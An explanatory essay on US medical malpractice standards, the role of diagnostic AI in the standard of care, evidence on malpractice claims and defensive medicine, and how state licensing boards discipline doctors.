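Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) say in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, but not just because the jurors would have done things differently. The patient normally needs a qualified expert to testify that the care fell below what doctors regard as competent, unless the fault is obvious to anyone. Hall, one of the three lawyers who drafted the Restatement, insists that professional opinion still governs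 and that the principle of *The T.J. Hooper* does not fully apply to doctors.

Under section 5, doctors can be held liable for lagging behind what their profession believes, but not for sharing its mistaken beliefs. Peters gives an example of each. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. A patient harmed by that neglect could probably find doctors willing to call it incompetent. But cancer surgeons sincerely believed in the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation that turned out to be worthless, and Peters says their confidence delayed clinical trials for decades. A patient who sued them under section 5 at the time would have struggled to find an expert to testify against them. Helling would probably have lost too, since the experts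 on both sides agreed with the age limit.

Clinical guidelines, published recommendations for treating a condition, can help show what care doctors consider competent. Under section 6(b), a jury can clear a doctor on evidence that she followed a relevant, authoritative guideline, even if no expert testifies for her. A patient who shows only that the doctor ignored a guideline still needs expert testimony to prove negligence.

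Hall illustrates this with breast screening. A federally backed panel of experts says that women at ordinary risk don't need a mammogram more than once every two years. Suppose a doctor gives that advice, and the patient learns she has advanced cancer twenty months after her last scan. With the panel's guideline, the doctor can take the defence to a jury, even if the patient's expert prefers annual scans. If the patient has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to have annual scans, her claim fails.

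Two lawyers who represent patients, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, call this unfair. Hall replies that there is often more than one acceptable treatment, so departing from a single guideline proves little. He adds that guidelines often describe ideal care. His reply is consistent with the distinction between a minimum standard and a quality judgment, because a doctor can fall short of the ideal and still be well above the minimum.

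Stewart and Peck also worry, reasonably, that doctors could write guidelines to excuse bad practice. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a court refused to rely on professional guidelines because it thought the organisations behind them were serving "their members' own interests". Section 6(b) applies only to authoritative guidelines, and patients may call experts to challenge them, but these safeguards depend on someone noticing the self-interest.

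No state court is known to have adopted section 5 by late 2026. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported opinion had examined the Restatement by March 2025, though Coleman says the Texas Supreme Court cited section 5(a) in 2024. He also says no court has treated section 6(b) as binding. The American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted section 5 in March 2026, but she was dissenting in a free-speech case about conversion therapy. Many states had abandoned custom as the standard long before the Restatement, so it changes little for them.

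### Should doctors set their own standard?

Courts like custom as a standard mainly because laypeople can apply it. Jurors only have to compare what the doctor did with what doctors usually do. They rely on expert witnesses to tell them what is usual, but Peters points out that these witnesses often don't know what share of the profession would have acted like the defendant. One critic thought that finding out would take a national survey. Patients also vary so much that there may be no usual practice for a particular case. In many states that officially follow custom, judges therefore let experts testify about whether the care was "acceptable", and jurors end up weighing opinions about good medicine anyway.

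One could survey what doctors regard as competent, just as one could survey what they do. The possibility of surveying custom, which its defenders could raise in reply, therefore does little to weaken section 5.

Custom is also supposed to be predictable, because a doctor can learn what the law expects by watching her colleagues. But this rewards her for copying them. University doctors have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited methods than to abandon those methods. Coleman describes a hospital doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain because the evidence puts his risk of a serious heart problem within thirty days below 1%. If most local doctors would have admitted him and he later has a heart attack, the custom rule counts against the doctor even though she followed the evidence. The *Bolam* test handles this case better, because the support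 of a responsible minority of doctors would protect her, but it equally protects a responsible minority whose methods are out of date.

The argument from trust has held up least well over time. Peters cites research showing that heart specialists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who don't, and that doctors who own a laboratory order far more of its tests. If a whole specialty earns money from an unnecessary operation, the operation can become customary. Surgeons who do it will probably also regard it as competent, so the approach in section 5 would not help much either.

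Peters argues that jurors are cautious, and that doctors win 70–80% of trials that independent medical reviewers consider toss-ups. But many of those trials took place under custom-based instructions, so we can't infer from them how jurors would behave without such instructions. It is also unclear how much faster medicine improves when the legal standard changes, since doctors have other reasons for being slow to adopt better practices.

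Section 5 seems better than the custom rule for catching neglect that doctors themselves would condemn, since jurors can still rely on doctors to identify it. Neither rule helps a patient much when the whole profession shares a mistaken belief. A court has little chance of discovering that all the surgeons who could testify are wrong about an operation, though a clinical trial has a much better chance.

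### When a machine diagnoses better

A machine that diagnoses better than doctors would strain all these rules. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that American malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use it. A hospital that relied on its doctors alone would fall below the standard of care, and patients harmed by a missed diagnosis could sue both the hospital and the doctor. The paper cites a Google system that already matched experienced dermatologists at recognising skin cancer, but notes the objection that the system had only sorted a fixed set of test images, which is easier than a dermatologist's job.

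How soon a court would require such a machine depends on the rule it applies. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could require one even while most hospitals had none. Under section 5, doctors would first have to regard diagnosis without the machine as incompetent, which might take a while if the machine threatened their jobs. In England, *Bolam* would protect doctors who diagnosed without the machine for as long as a responsible body of doctors could give defensible reasons for doing so. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* describes American injury law as poorly suited to leading reform, because it adapts to existing practice. That suggests a legal duty to use the machine would come late, though Froomkin and colleagues note that cost alone could lead hospitals to adopt it.

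Once the duty exists, doctors have good reason to stop using their own judgment. Suppose a machine is right about whether patients have a disease 95% of the time, a doctor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14% of cases:

(0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

The machine is right in about two-thirds of those disagreements (0.095 / 0.14) and the doctor in the other third. If she overrides it and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that she ignored a better diagnostician. If she defers to it and the machine is wrong, she has followed the standard of care. Always deferring is therefore safest for her, even though she would have caught a machine error in 4.5% of all cases. Froomkin and colleagues call overriding the machine a "terrible malpractice risk".

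Always deferring is also better for patients than always overriding, since 95% is higher than 90%. But patients then lose the chance that somebody will work out which disagreements the doctor is right about. If the machine learned from doctors' diagnoses, the two may make many of the same mistakes, and the doctor will catch fewer of its errors than in the example.

Froomkin and colleagues worry more about the later effects of machines taking over a specialty. Hospitals then need fewer specialists and train fewer, so fewer people remain who could notice a machine's mistakes. Training future machines also requires data, much of which comes from human doctors. They call the result a "diagnostic monoculture", in which medicine and the courts settle on a single mechanised way of diagnosing. Suppose the machine consistently misdiagnoses one disease as another, and every hospital treats patients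 accordingly. The records will then contain hardly any patients who received the right treatment, and so little evidence that the others needed different treatment. The danger grows if a second machine chooses the treatment, because patients with the same symptoms may then all get the same one.

When human doctors customarily make a mistake, it is easier to discover because some doctors usually don't follow the custom. The dose given in New Bedford looked high because doctors in Boston gave a lower one. If both cities used the same machine, an expert witness would have no such difference to point out.

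Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies, including control groups, rival AI systems that check one another and even a return to local standards of care. They settle on changing the standard of care to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors, and that it could conflict with a patient's interest in the most accurate diagnosis. Meaningful participation would also be hard to enforce. A doctor who approves every diagnosis in ten seconds would technically be taking part, and a court could not tell from her signature whether she was still able to disagree. She would also need to be legally safe when she did disagree, even if the machine turned out to be right.

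## What malpractice suits catch and miss

A court judges only the cases that patients bring. Before any expert testifies about the standard of care, a patient has to suspect that something went wrong, find a lawyer and file a claim. Malpractice suits can therefore miss negligence when injured patients don't sue, and patients can also sue doctors who did nothing wrong.

### Patients who never sue

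The best-known measurement of the missing suits comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, for which Brennan and colleagues reviewed patient records from 51 randomly chosen hospitals in New York State. They weighted the sample to represent all 2.7 million patients discharged from the state's hospitals in 1984. Reviewers attributed 27.6% of the injuries caused by medical care to negligence, which comes to 27,179 negligent injuries statewide, including 6,895 deaths.

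*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the same records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients in the sample with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting, the rate was 1.53%, or about one claim for every 65 negligent injuries. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight claims (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%), but even at the upper limit, about 97% of negligent injuries would not have led to a claim.

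Most of the claims in the sample did not concern an injury that the reviewers had blamed on negligence. If 1.53% of New York's 27,179 negligent injuries led to claims, they account for only about 416 of the state's 3,570 claims, and nearly 90% of claims came from other patients. Comparing the statewide totals, which gives one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, therefore makes the gap between negligent injuries and claims look much smaller than it is.

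A claim was still informative. About 0.12% of patients without a negligent injury filed one, so negligently injured patients were roughly 13 times as likely to file. But negligent injuries are rare, with odds of about 1 to 97 for a given patient. A claim multiplies those odds by 13, which raises them to about 1 to 7.5.

Both figures depend on reviewers who often disagreed about negligence and worked only from hospital records, so the reviewers may have missed negligence behind some of the claims. They also counted only negligence that injured someone.

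### Claims without an error

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, started instead from 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, covering surgery, obstetrics, medication and missed or delayed diagnosis. Doctors trained in the relevant field spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and rated the evidence that an error had caused the injury on a scale of 1 to 6, with 4 or more counting as an error. They found no error in 37% of the claims and no injury in another 3%.

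That result reflects far better on patients and their lawyers than the New York one, but the two studies measured different things. The reviewers in Studdert and colleagues' study read the insurers' files, which include whatever information emerged during the dispute. They looked for errors, which are not always negligent. They also knew whether the insurer had paid, which may have influenced them.

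The insurers' payments compare with the reviewers' findings as follows:

| Reviewers' finding | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 653 | 236 |
| Injury, but no error | 145 | 370 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 |

Payment matched the reviewers' judgment in 73% of these claims. In 16% of claims, patients received nothing despite an error, and in about 10% they received money without one. When claims without an error were paid, the average payment was $313,205, compared with $521,560 for paid claims with an error.

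Payments matched the reviewers' judgment in 73% of claims, but an insurer who paid every claim would have matched it in 62%. Payments also agreed with the reviewers less closely than a second doctor did. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.45 between payments and reviewers, and 0.63 between the two doctors when a second one reviewed some of the same files. Some of the mismatches between payments and reviewers are probably the reviewers' mistakes.

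Payments most often matched the reviewing doctors' judgments when the case was clear. Insurers paid 84% of the claims in which the reviewer was virtually certain of an error and 19% of those with little or no evidence of one. They paid 52% of the claims that reviewers narrowly judged not to involve an error. Reviewers agreed much more closely about surgical errors (kappa 0.80) than about missed or delayed diagnoses (0.42).

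Only 15% of the claims went to a verdict, and patients usually lost those. They won 9% of the verdicts in cases without an error and 43% in cases with one. Out of court, they received payment in 34% and 77% of such cases, respectively. Juries seem to be good at clearing blameless doctors and poor at recognising errors, though the errors that reached them were probably harder to prove than most, because insurers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose.

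### Doctors with several claims

A single claim may be bad luck, but a series of them is stronger evidence about a doctor. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal register. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) used the register to analyze 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 doctors over ten years. About 1% of all doctors, each with at least two paid claims, accounted for 32% of those claims.

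Repeat claims were far more common than chance would produce. If 66,426 claims had fallen at random on roughly 900,000 doctors, only about 7% of the claims would have gone to doctors with two or more. Part of the excess comes from the kind of work doctors do. Neurosurgeons had four times psychiatrists' risk of a repeat claim. But past claims predicted new ones even after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Compared with a doctor who had one paid claim, a doctor with three had three times the risk of another, and a 24% chance of one within two years.

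In Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016), Studdert calls doctors with repeated claims "frequent flyers" and notes that they also differ from their colleagues in age and gender. An overseer could use these differences to decide whom to examine more closely. Going further on claims alone would be rash, because three-quarters of the doctors with three paid claims had no new one in the next two years. Also, 68% of paid claims were against doctors who had only one, so even an overseer who dealt perfectly with the repeat cases would not address most claims.

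Most doctors with repeated claims keep working. Among some 481,000 American doctors who treated patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, between 2008 and 2015, more than 90% of those with five or more paid claims continued to practise, although their odds of leaving medicine were 45% higher than those of doctors with none. Doctors with many claims were not clearly more likely to move to another state, even though the register was created partly out of fear that incompetent doctors would escape their records that way. However, they had more than twice the odds of going into solo practice, where they have no partners to notice their mistakes.

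Hospitals must consult the register before they let a doctor practise there, and licensing boards also receive malpractice reports. But when a hospital settles a case in its own name, the doctor's name may never appear in the register.

### Does the threat of a suit improve care?

Suits could do some good even if they catch few negligent doctors, provided that the rest take more care for fear of being next. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, point out that this works only if doctors believe that good care keeps them out of court. The New York figures give them little reason to believe it, since few negligent injuries led to claims and most claims followed something else. Doctors also rely heavily on rumour and anecdote for their idea of the risk. Most carry insurance, so a suit costs them mainly time, stress and reputation. Even so, 31% of American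 doctors have faced one at some point, according to survey data from 2016 to 2022 cited in Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the risk of being sued with the quality of care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found any link. The obstetric studies were more divided, with 9 finding no significant link and 7 finding limited evidence of one.

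Sage and Underhill accept the overall conclusion but identify two weaknesses in the underlying studies. In 21 of the 37, the measure of legal risk included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. These rise when doctors are negligent, so bad care may have caused the claims and hidden any benefit from the threat of being sued. Many of the other studies looked at changes in state law, which are less prone to this problem. But doctors can't respond to a legal change they haven't heard of, and they often don't know their state's law.

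Courtemanche and Garuccio, with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, reviewed more than 100 results on *tort reform*, meaning laws that make suits harder to win or less rewarding. The reform with the most evidence is a cap on damages for pain and suffering. They conclude that caps lower the risk of claims without generally making patients worse off. But one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. They also warn that a study can find no effect simply because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

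The legal standard seems to matter more than the size of the award. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that when states stopped comparing doctors with their neighbours and adopted a national standard, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30–50%. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found that local surgery rates also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural counties. So doctors do respond to the legal standard, but the standard in these cases was what other doctors did, and following it improves care only where the national habit is better than the local one.

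Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, examined quality directly and found evidence that treatment improved when a state began to expect a higher clinical standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good. Raising a minimum standard should have this effect, since doctors who already meet the new standard don't need to change. Frakes and Jena did not find that care got worse when states lowered the standard or capped damages, so doctors may keep good habits after the legal pressure eases.

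### Defensive medicine

Fear of a suit can also change care in ways that don't help the patient. *Defensive medicine* is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to avoid being sued. A doctor may order a scan she thinks pointless, or refuse to do a risky operation that a patient needs. In surveys, doctors regularly report both, but to measure the effect on spending, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot.

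Active-duty US military personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their dependants can sue in either case. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to study nearly 12 million people. Base hospitals might be cheaper for reasons unrelated to the law, so the dependants serve as a comparison group. If dependants cost 10% less to treat on base than off it, and active-duty patients cost 15% less, the extra five percentage points would be the estimated effect of immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to hospitals they could sue.

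Immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5% under both methods. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital, although the published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence on spending and outcomes only "suggestive". Active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from extra tests. These doctors also still have superiors and colleagues who can object to bad work, so the study does not show what would happen without any oversight.

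Caps on damages, unlike immunity, have no consistent effect on testing, and the reason is less clear. Perhaps a cap reduces the sum at stake but leaves the ordeal of being sued nearly unchanged, whereas immunity removes it. Fear of suits also doesn't always lead to more treatment. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a later paper by Frakes and Gruber in which military immunity led to more caesareans.

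*National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimates that medical liability costs the United States $55.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending. Defensive medicine accounts for $45.6 billion of this, according to California Healthline's *Medical Malpractice Tab Now Greater Than $55B Annually, Study Finds*. That is about 2% of health spending and eight times the $5.72 billion paid out on malpractice claims that year. The $45.6 billion figure is probably the best available, but it rests on many assumptions. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* gives a range of $46 billion to $300 billion, with most estimates between $50 billion and $65 billion.

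The same review describes evidence that defensive medicine protects doctors from malpractice claims. Doctors whose hospital patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost $19,725. The extra spending may have improved care or just left patients with less to complain about.

### What else suits are for

Malpractice suits serve several purposes besides detecting and deterring negligence. Sage and Underhill also list paying for the patient's losses, holding the person who caused the harm accountable, and giving an ordinary patient some power over a large hospital. Lawyers can also force the other side to hand over evidence, so a suit can reveal why someone was hurt. In the Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent*, Mello likewise credits the system with compensation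 and "corrective justice", and asks whether reform could provide them at a lower cost.

Compensation is a weak defence of the present system because it reaches only the patients who claim. In New York, only about one in 65 patients with negligent injuries did so. Studdert and colleagues found that claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and that for every dollar awarded to patients, lawyers, experts and other overheads cost another 54 cents. Most of the total cost came from claims that involved errors, so keeping out all the others would have saved at most 16% of it.

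The argument from information is stronger. Studdert and colleagues expected lawyers who gambled on weak claims to choose close calls with serious injuries, but the claims without errors did not fit that pattern. They suggest instead that patients and their lawyers often cannot tell what happened until a claim gives them access to records and experts. If a family sues, learns that nobody made a mistake and receives nothing, counting their claim as a false alarm ignores that they found out something the hospital may not have told them.

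But Sage and Underhill write that many doctors experience a malpractice claim as something close to a criminal accusation, and become less open as a result. They would put more of the liability on hospitals, which can run programmes to explain an injury promptly, offer compensation and learn from the error. Such a programme could reach patients who would never have sued, but only if the hospital looks for its own mistakes and admits them.

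## What medical licensing boards discipline doctors for

A licensing board can discipline a doctor even if no patient sues. A patient who goes to court has to prove that bad care injured her, but in many states a board only has to show that the care was bad enough. The board can then reprimand the doctor, limit what he may do or take away his licence. Sawicki's *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline* (2010) describes the licence as a minimum standard, so patients have to work out for themselves which doctors are excellent.

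Recent figures mostly contradict the view, held by Sawicki and many other critics, that boards spend too much effort on doctors' private misbehaviour, such as tax fraud and drunk driving, and too little on bad medicine. If the critics are right, boards do little about the negligence that lawsuits miss. Boards do seem to find it harder to act on complaints about poor care than on complaints about drugs or crime.

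### From complaint to sanction

Boards mostly wait for somebody to report a problem. Sawicki notes that they rarely audit doctors at random or make them requalify. The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) gives figures for each stage after a report arrives.

California's medical board received 9,707 complaints about doctors in the year to June 2025. When a patient complains that a surgeon botched an operation, staff check that the board has authority over the matter, and a doctor working as a paid consultant can review the complaint and advise whether it needs a formal investigation. Since January 2025 the board has also offered interviews to people who complain about the quality of care, and it held 459 in the first six months.

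Most complaints never reach an investigator. That year the board's complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints and sent 1,012 to investigators. In about a fifth of the closed complaints, the complainant stopped responding. Staff found no violation in another fifth and too little evidence in slightly more than a fifth. Many of the rest were outside the board's authority or repeated an earlier complaint.

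The board also recruits expert reviewers for cases about treatment, who must be practising doctors with no disciplinary record and be willing to testify. If the evidence looks strong enough, investigators refer the case to the state's Attorney General, whose lawyers can file a formal charge called an accusation. Investigators referred 445 cases that year, and the lawyers filed 239 accusations. The doctor can then give up his licence or contest the charge. The board has seats for eight doctors and seven members of the public, and it hears disciplinary matters in two panels.

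This process is slow, and investigations by sworn officers alone take about a year and a half on average. If a doctor seems too dangerous to keep practicing in the meantime, the board can seek an emergency suspension or restriction. It obtained 56 that year, but only eight were for gross negligence or incompetence, compared with 28 for illness or for drug or alcohol abuse.

### How bad the care has to be

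The threshold for discipline varies by state. *The Disparity in State-Based Quality of Care Disciplinary Standards* (2005) surveyed the law in the fifty states and Washington, D.C., though some states may have changed their rules since. At least 13 states let a board discipline a doctor for ordinary negligence, so a single careless act could be enough. Another 17, including California and New York, required gross negligence. About 13 more had both standards, often without explaining when each applied. Arizona was clearer than most, allowing discipline for ordinary negligence and a heavier penalty for gross negligence.

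New York's courts have held that a series of negligent acts can together amount to gross negligence. Many states also review a doctor's work automatically after several complaints or lawsuits in a short time, such as three in five years. But in a state that requires gross negligence for discipline, a doctor could still go undisciplined for a series of smaller, unrelated mistakes that would have led to discipline in another state.

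States also define gross negligence differently. California courts ask how far the care fell below the ordinary standard, which another doctor has to judge. Missouri courts ask whether the doctor showed "conscious indifference" to a professional duty, and Nebraska courts ask whether the conduct was "flagrant, shameful, not to be excused". A layperson might be more comfortable with the last two tests, but would usually still need a doctor to explain what the defendant should have noticed. The differences may not matter much in practice, because the survey found that courts seemed to reach the same results under all the definitions.

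A state may have a good reason to choose the higher threshold. Proving ordinary negligence in every case is expensive, and an underfunded board will have to drop or settle cases by criteria that outsiders can't see. The survey suggests that a board might do better with a narrower standard it can afford to enforce consistently.

### Poor care in recent figures

Poor care was the most common reason for discipline in California in 2024–25. Of 364 disciplinary outcomes, 136 (37%) were for gross negligence or incompetence, 41 for inappropriate prescribing, 41 for the doctor's own abuse of drugs or alcohol, and 21 for sexual misconduct. The board was no more lenient about poor care than about drug and alcohol abuse. Doctors lost or gave up their licences in 32% of the negligence cases and 29% of the drug and alcohol cases.

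The picture changes when the outcomes are set against the complaints. The board sorts the two into slightly different categories, so the pairing here is approximate:

| California, 2024–25 | Complaints | Outcomes | Outcomes per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or incompetence | 4,588 | 136 | 3 |
| Unprofessional conduct, including sexual misconduct | 2,650 | 100 | 4 |
| Personal conduct, such as substance abuse and crime | 314 | 53 | 17 |
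| Health and safety, such as excessive prescribing | 211 | 41 | 19 |

California disciplines roughly one doctor for every 34 complaints about negligence, and one for every six about personal conduct. These ratios are not success rates, because a case can take years, so most of the outcomes belong to complaints from earlier years, and 55 of the 364 outcomes were for breaking the terms of an earlier probation. But the state has received between 9,500 and 10,200 complaints in each of the past five years, so the mismatch in timing probably doesn't distort the ratios much.

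Much of that gap probably comes from who complains. Government agencies, including the police, sent in 56% of the complaints about personal conduct, some of which would have come with a conviction. They sent in only 6% of the complaints about negligence, while members of the public sent in 76%. A low ratio could mean that many of the negligence complaints were mistaken or that the board was missing a lot of negligence, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

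The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* covers physician assistants and a few other professions as well as doctors. The board opened 3,938 cases in 2025. The main allegation was substandard care in 1,545 of them and substandard prescribing in 535, together 53% of the total. The board took 230 adverse public actions. Quality of care was a cause in 99 of these (43%), and prescribing was a cause in 44.

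One action can have several causes, so the 99 and the 44 may overlap. The number of actions involving care or prescribing is therefore between 99, if they overlap completely, and 143, if they don't overlap at all. That is 4.8 to 6.9 actions for every 100 such cases opened, compared with 4.7 to 7.1 for all other cases. As in California, the actions and the new cases come from partly different years, but there is no sign here that the board neglects poor care.

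The board also sent 459 private letters of concern in 2025, twice the number of public actions. It uses private action for possible departures from accepted standards, often because the evidence is too weak or there were mitigating circumstances. Counts of public discipline therefore miss many of the cases in which a board thought the care might have been poor.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (Saver, 2024). Saver's assistants read the records of 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states, most of them covering January 2020 to May 2023, and noted every reason for each sanction. Negligence was the most common reason, cited in 1,911 proceedings (61%). Poor record-keeping was cited in 990, inappropriate prescribing in 901, criminal activity in 599, alcohol or drug abuse in 320, and sexual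 or other boundary violations with patients in 198.

The critics have a better case on false medical claims, Saver's main subject. Only six proceedings involved misinformation spread to the public, and 21 involved misinformation given to patients. One explanation is that boards prefer offences that are easy to prove. Simone Gold, a doctor who promoted discredited treatments for Covid-19, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Her plea automatically made her California licence inactive, so the board did not have to decide whether her medical claims were false.

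Most poor care can go undisciplined even when it is the most common reason boards discipline doctors. The California board's 136 outcomes for gross negligence or incompetence amount to fewer than one per thousand of the state's about 155,000 licensed doctors. Negligent injuries are far more common, as the Harvard study of New York's hospitals found. Most would not count as gross negligence, so a board with a threshold like California's would not discipline most negligence even if it knew about every case.

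### Older studies and the 76% figure

The critics' view had more support a generation ago. *State Medical Boards and Medical Discipline*, a 1990 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General that Sawicki cites, attributed 11.5% of disciplinary actions in 1988 to incompetence and 57% to bad prescribing, impairment and narcotics violations. A few years earlier, one board's director had told federal inspectors that "we've never had a disciplinary action based on malpractice". Timothy Jost and colleagues, whose 1993 study Sawicki quotes, concluded that most disciplinary actions did not focus directly on clinical competence. They found that only 2.5% of public complaints led to formal discipline.

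Sawicki's count, from national data for 1999 to 2008, found that 14.2% of disciplinary actions were clearly about clinical matters. Other researchers put the share between 19% and about a third, depending on the database. But a quarter of the actions in Sawicki's data had no usable reason recorded, as did more than 65% in one of the other databases. This often happens when a doctor settles, because the board then never formally finds the doctor guilty. A surgeon who accepts a sanction after a series of botched operations may therefore be missing from the count of clinical cases.

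The categories also make the figures hard to interpret. Prescribing opioids without examining the patient is bad medicine, but the 1988 figures group such cases with doctors' own addictions. *Characteristics, Predictors and Reasons for Regulatory Body Disciplinary Action in Health Care* (2021), a review of 108 studies, found that researchers categorised the reasons for discipline so differently that it could not reliably rank them. Boards probably act on poor care more often than they did in the 1980s, but any estimate of how much more would be unreliable.

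*Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* (Rotenstein, Dadlani and colleagues, 2022) found 5,032 actions for substance use, psychological impairment or physical impairment between 2004 and 2020, of which 3,841 (76.3%) were for substance use. The study looked only at these three categories, so it left out negligence, fraud and sexual misconduct. The Becker's Hospital Review headline, *76% of physician license actions related to substance abuse*, seems to support the critics strongly, but it wrongly presents the figure as a share of all license actions.

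The total should have raised doubts because it works out at about 300 actions a year nationwide, whereas Saver found more than 3,000 proceedings in five states in under three and a half years. Alcohol or drug abuse figured in about 10% of those proceedings. Rotenstein and colleagues found that the rate of discipline for such abuse fell from 5.6 actions per 10,000 doctors in 2004 to 1.6 in 2020.

### Ohio and Indiana

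A doctor's chance of serious discipline depends heavily on the state. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook for the American consumer group Public Citizen, counted actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. Ohio's board took 1.82 of these a year per 1,000 doctors, while Indiana's took 0.17. The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) also found significant differences between states.

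Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think doctors are worse in one state than another, so they attribute the differences to the boards. They conclude that many boards, perhaps most, are dangerously lax. If all boards had matched Ohio's rate, they would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023 instead of 1,196.

The first part of the argument is convincing. Ohio's doctors are very unlikely to be eleven times as dangerous as Indiana's, and chance can't explain the gap between Ohio's 290 actions and Indiana's 16 over three years. Pennsylvania's main board went from 30 serious actions in 2021 to none in 2023. This must reflect a change in the board's work or its reporting, because the conduct of the state's doctors could not have improved that much in two years.

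But a difference between boards doesn't show which of them is right. Oshel and Steinbrook accept that nobody has an objective standard for a board's performance. Kentucky's board once reached 2.29 actions per 1,000 doctors, but they say there is no evidence that even this rate would protect patients adequately. Sawicki adds that the rate of serious discipline for doctors is similar to the rate for lawyers and to the rate of felony convictions among the American public. That comparison is also weak evidence about whether boards are strict enough, since lawyers' regulators could be lax as well.

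The ranking also leaves out a good deal of discipline. Oshel and Steinbrook exclude probation because they think most of its conditions are unenforceable, but it was the most common outcome in California. Private letters like North Carolina's don't count either. The ranking also ignores the reasons for discipline, so a suspension for conduct that harmed no patient would raise a board's rate as much as one for dangerous surgery. Sawicki describes a doctor at a veterans' hospital who wounded himself during a bitter divorce, told the police that his wife had done it and then took it back. Ohio's board suspended him for six months, although no patient was harmed.

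The legal threshold explains little of the variation in states' discipline rates. Among the 13 states that the 2005 survey listed as disciplining doctors for ordinary negligence, the median rate in 2021–2023 was 0.64 serious actions per 1,000 doctors (using the M.D. board where a state has two). Among the 17 that required gross negligence, it was 0.60. Georgia, which disciplined for ordinary negligence, had a rate of 0.24, while North Dakota, which required gross negligence, had a rate of 1.39. The comparison is crude because the legal survey is two decades old and the rates cover every kind of offence. Still, it suggests that how a board uses its powers matters more than how the statute defines negligence.

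A board's resources, independence and membership may help explain how often it imposes severe discipline. McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023) report in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* that severe discipline is more common where boards have adequate budgets and staff, are independent of the state government and include members who aren't doctors.

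### What hospitals and colleagues report

A surgeon's colleagues are much better placed than patients to notice bad surgery, but they seldom complain to the board. Of California's 4,588 complaints about negligence or incompetence, 28 came from other licensed professionals or professional societies. Another 543 came from legally required reports, mostly from hospitals and insurers.

Hospitals decide which doctors may work in them, and they can restrict or withdraw that permission after colleagues review a doctor's work. They must report certain decisions of this kind to the state board and to the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal register that also records malpractice payments. California's board received 127 such reports in 2024–25. By the end of the year it had closed 41 of the cases and filed an accusation in one, and 85 were still pending.

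Licensing boards often take no action against doctors whose hospitals have restricted their work. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 doctors in the federal register whose hospitals or other organisations had restricted their work for more than 30 days. Only 51.8% had ever faced any board action, even a reprimand, and the share was 54.1% among the 933 whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. Some of those board actions may have been for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Boards had also never acted against 75% of the doctors with five or more malpractice payments.

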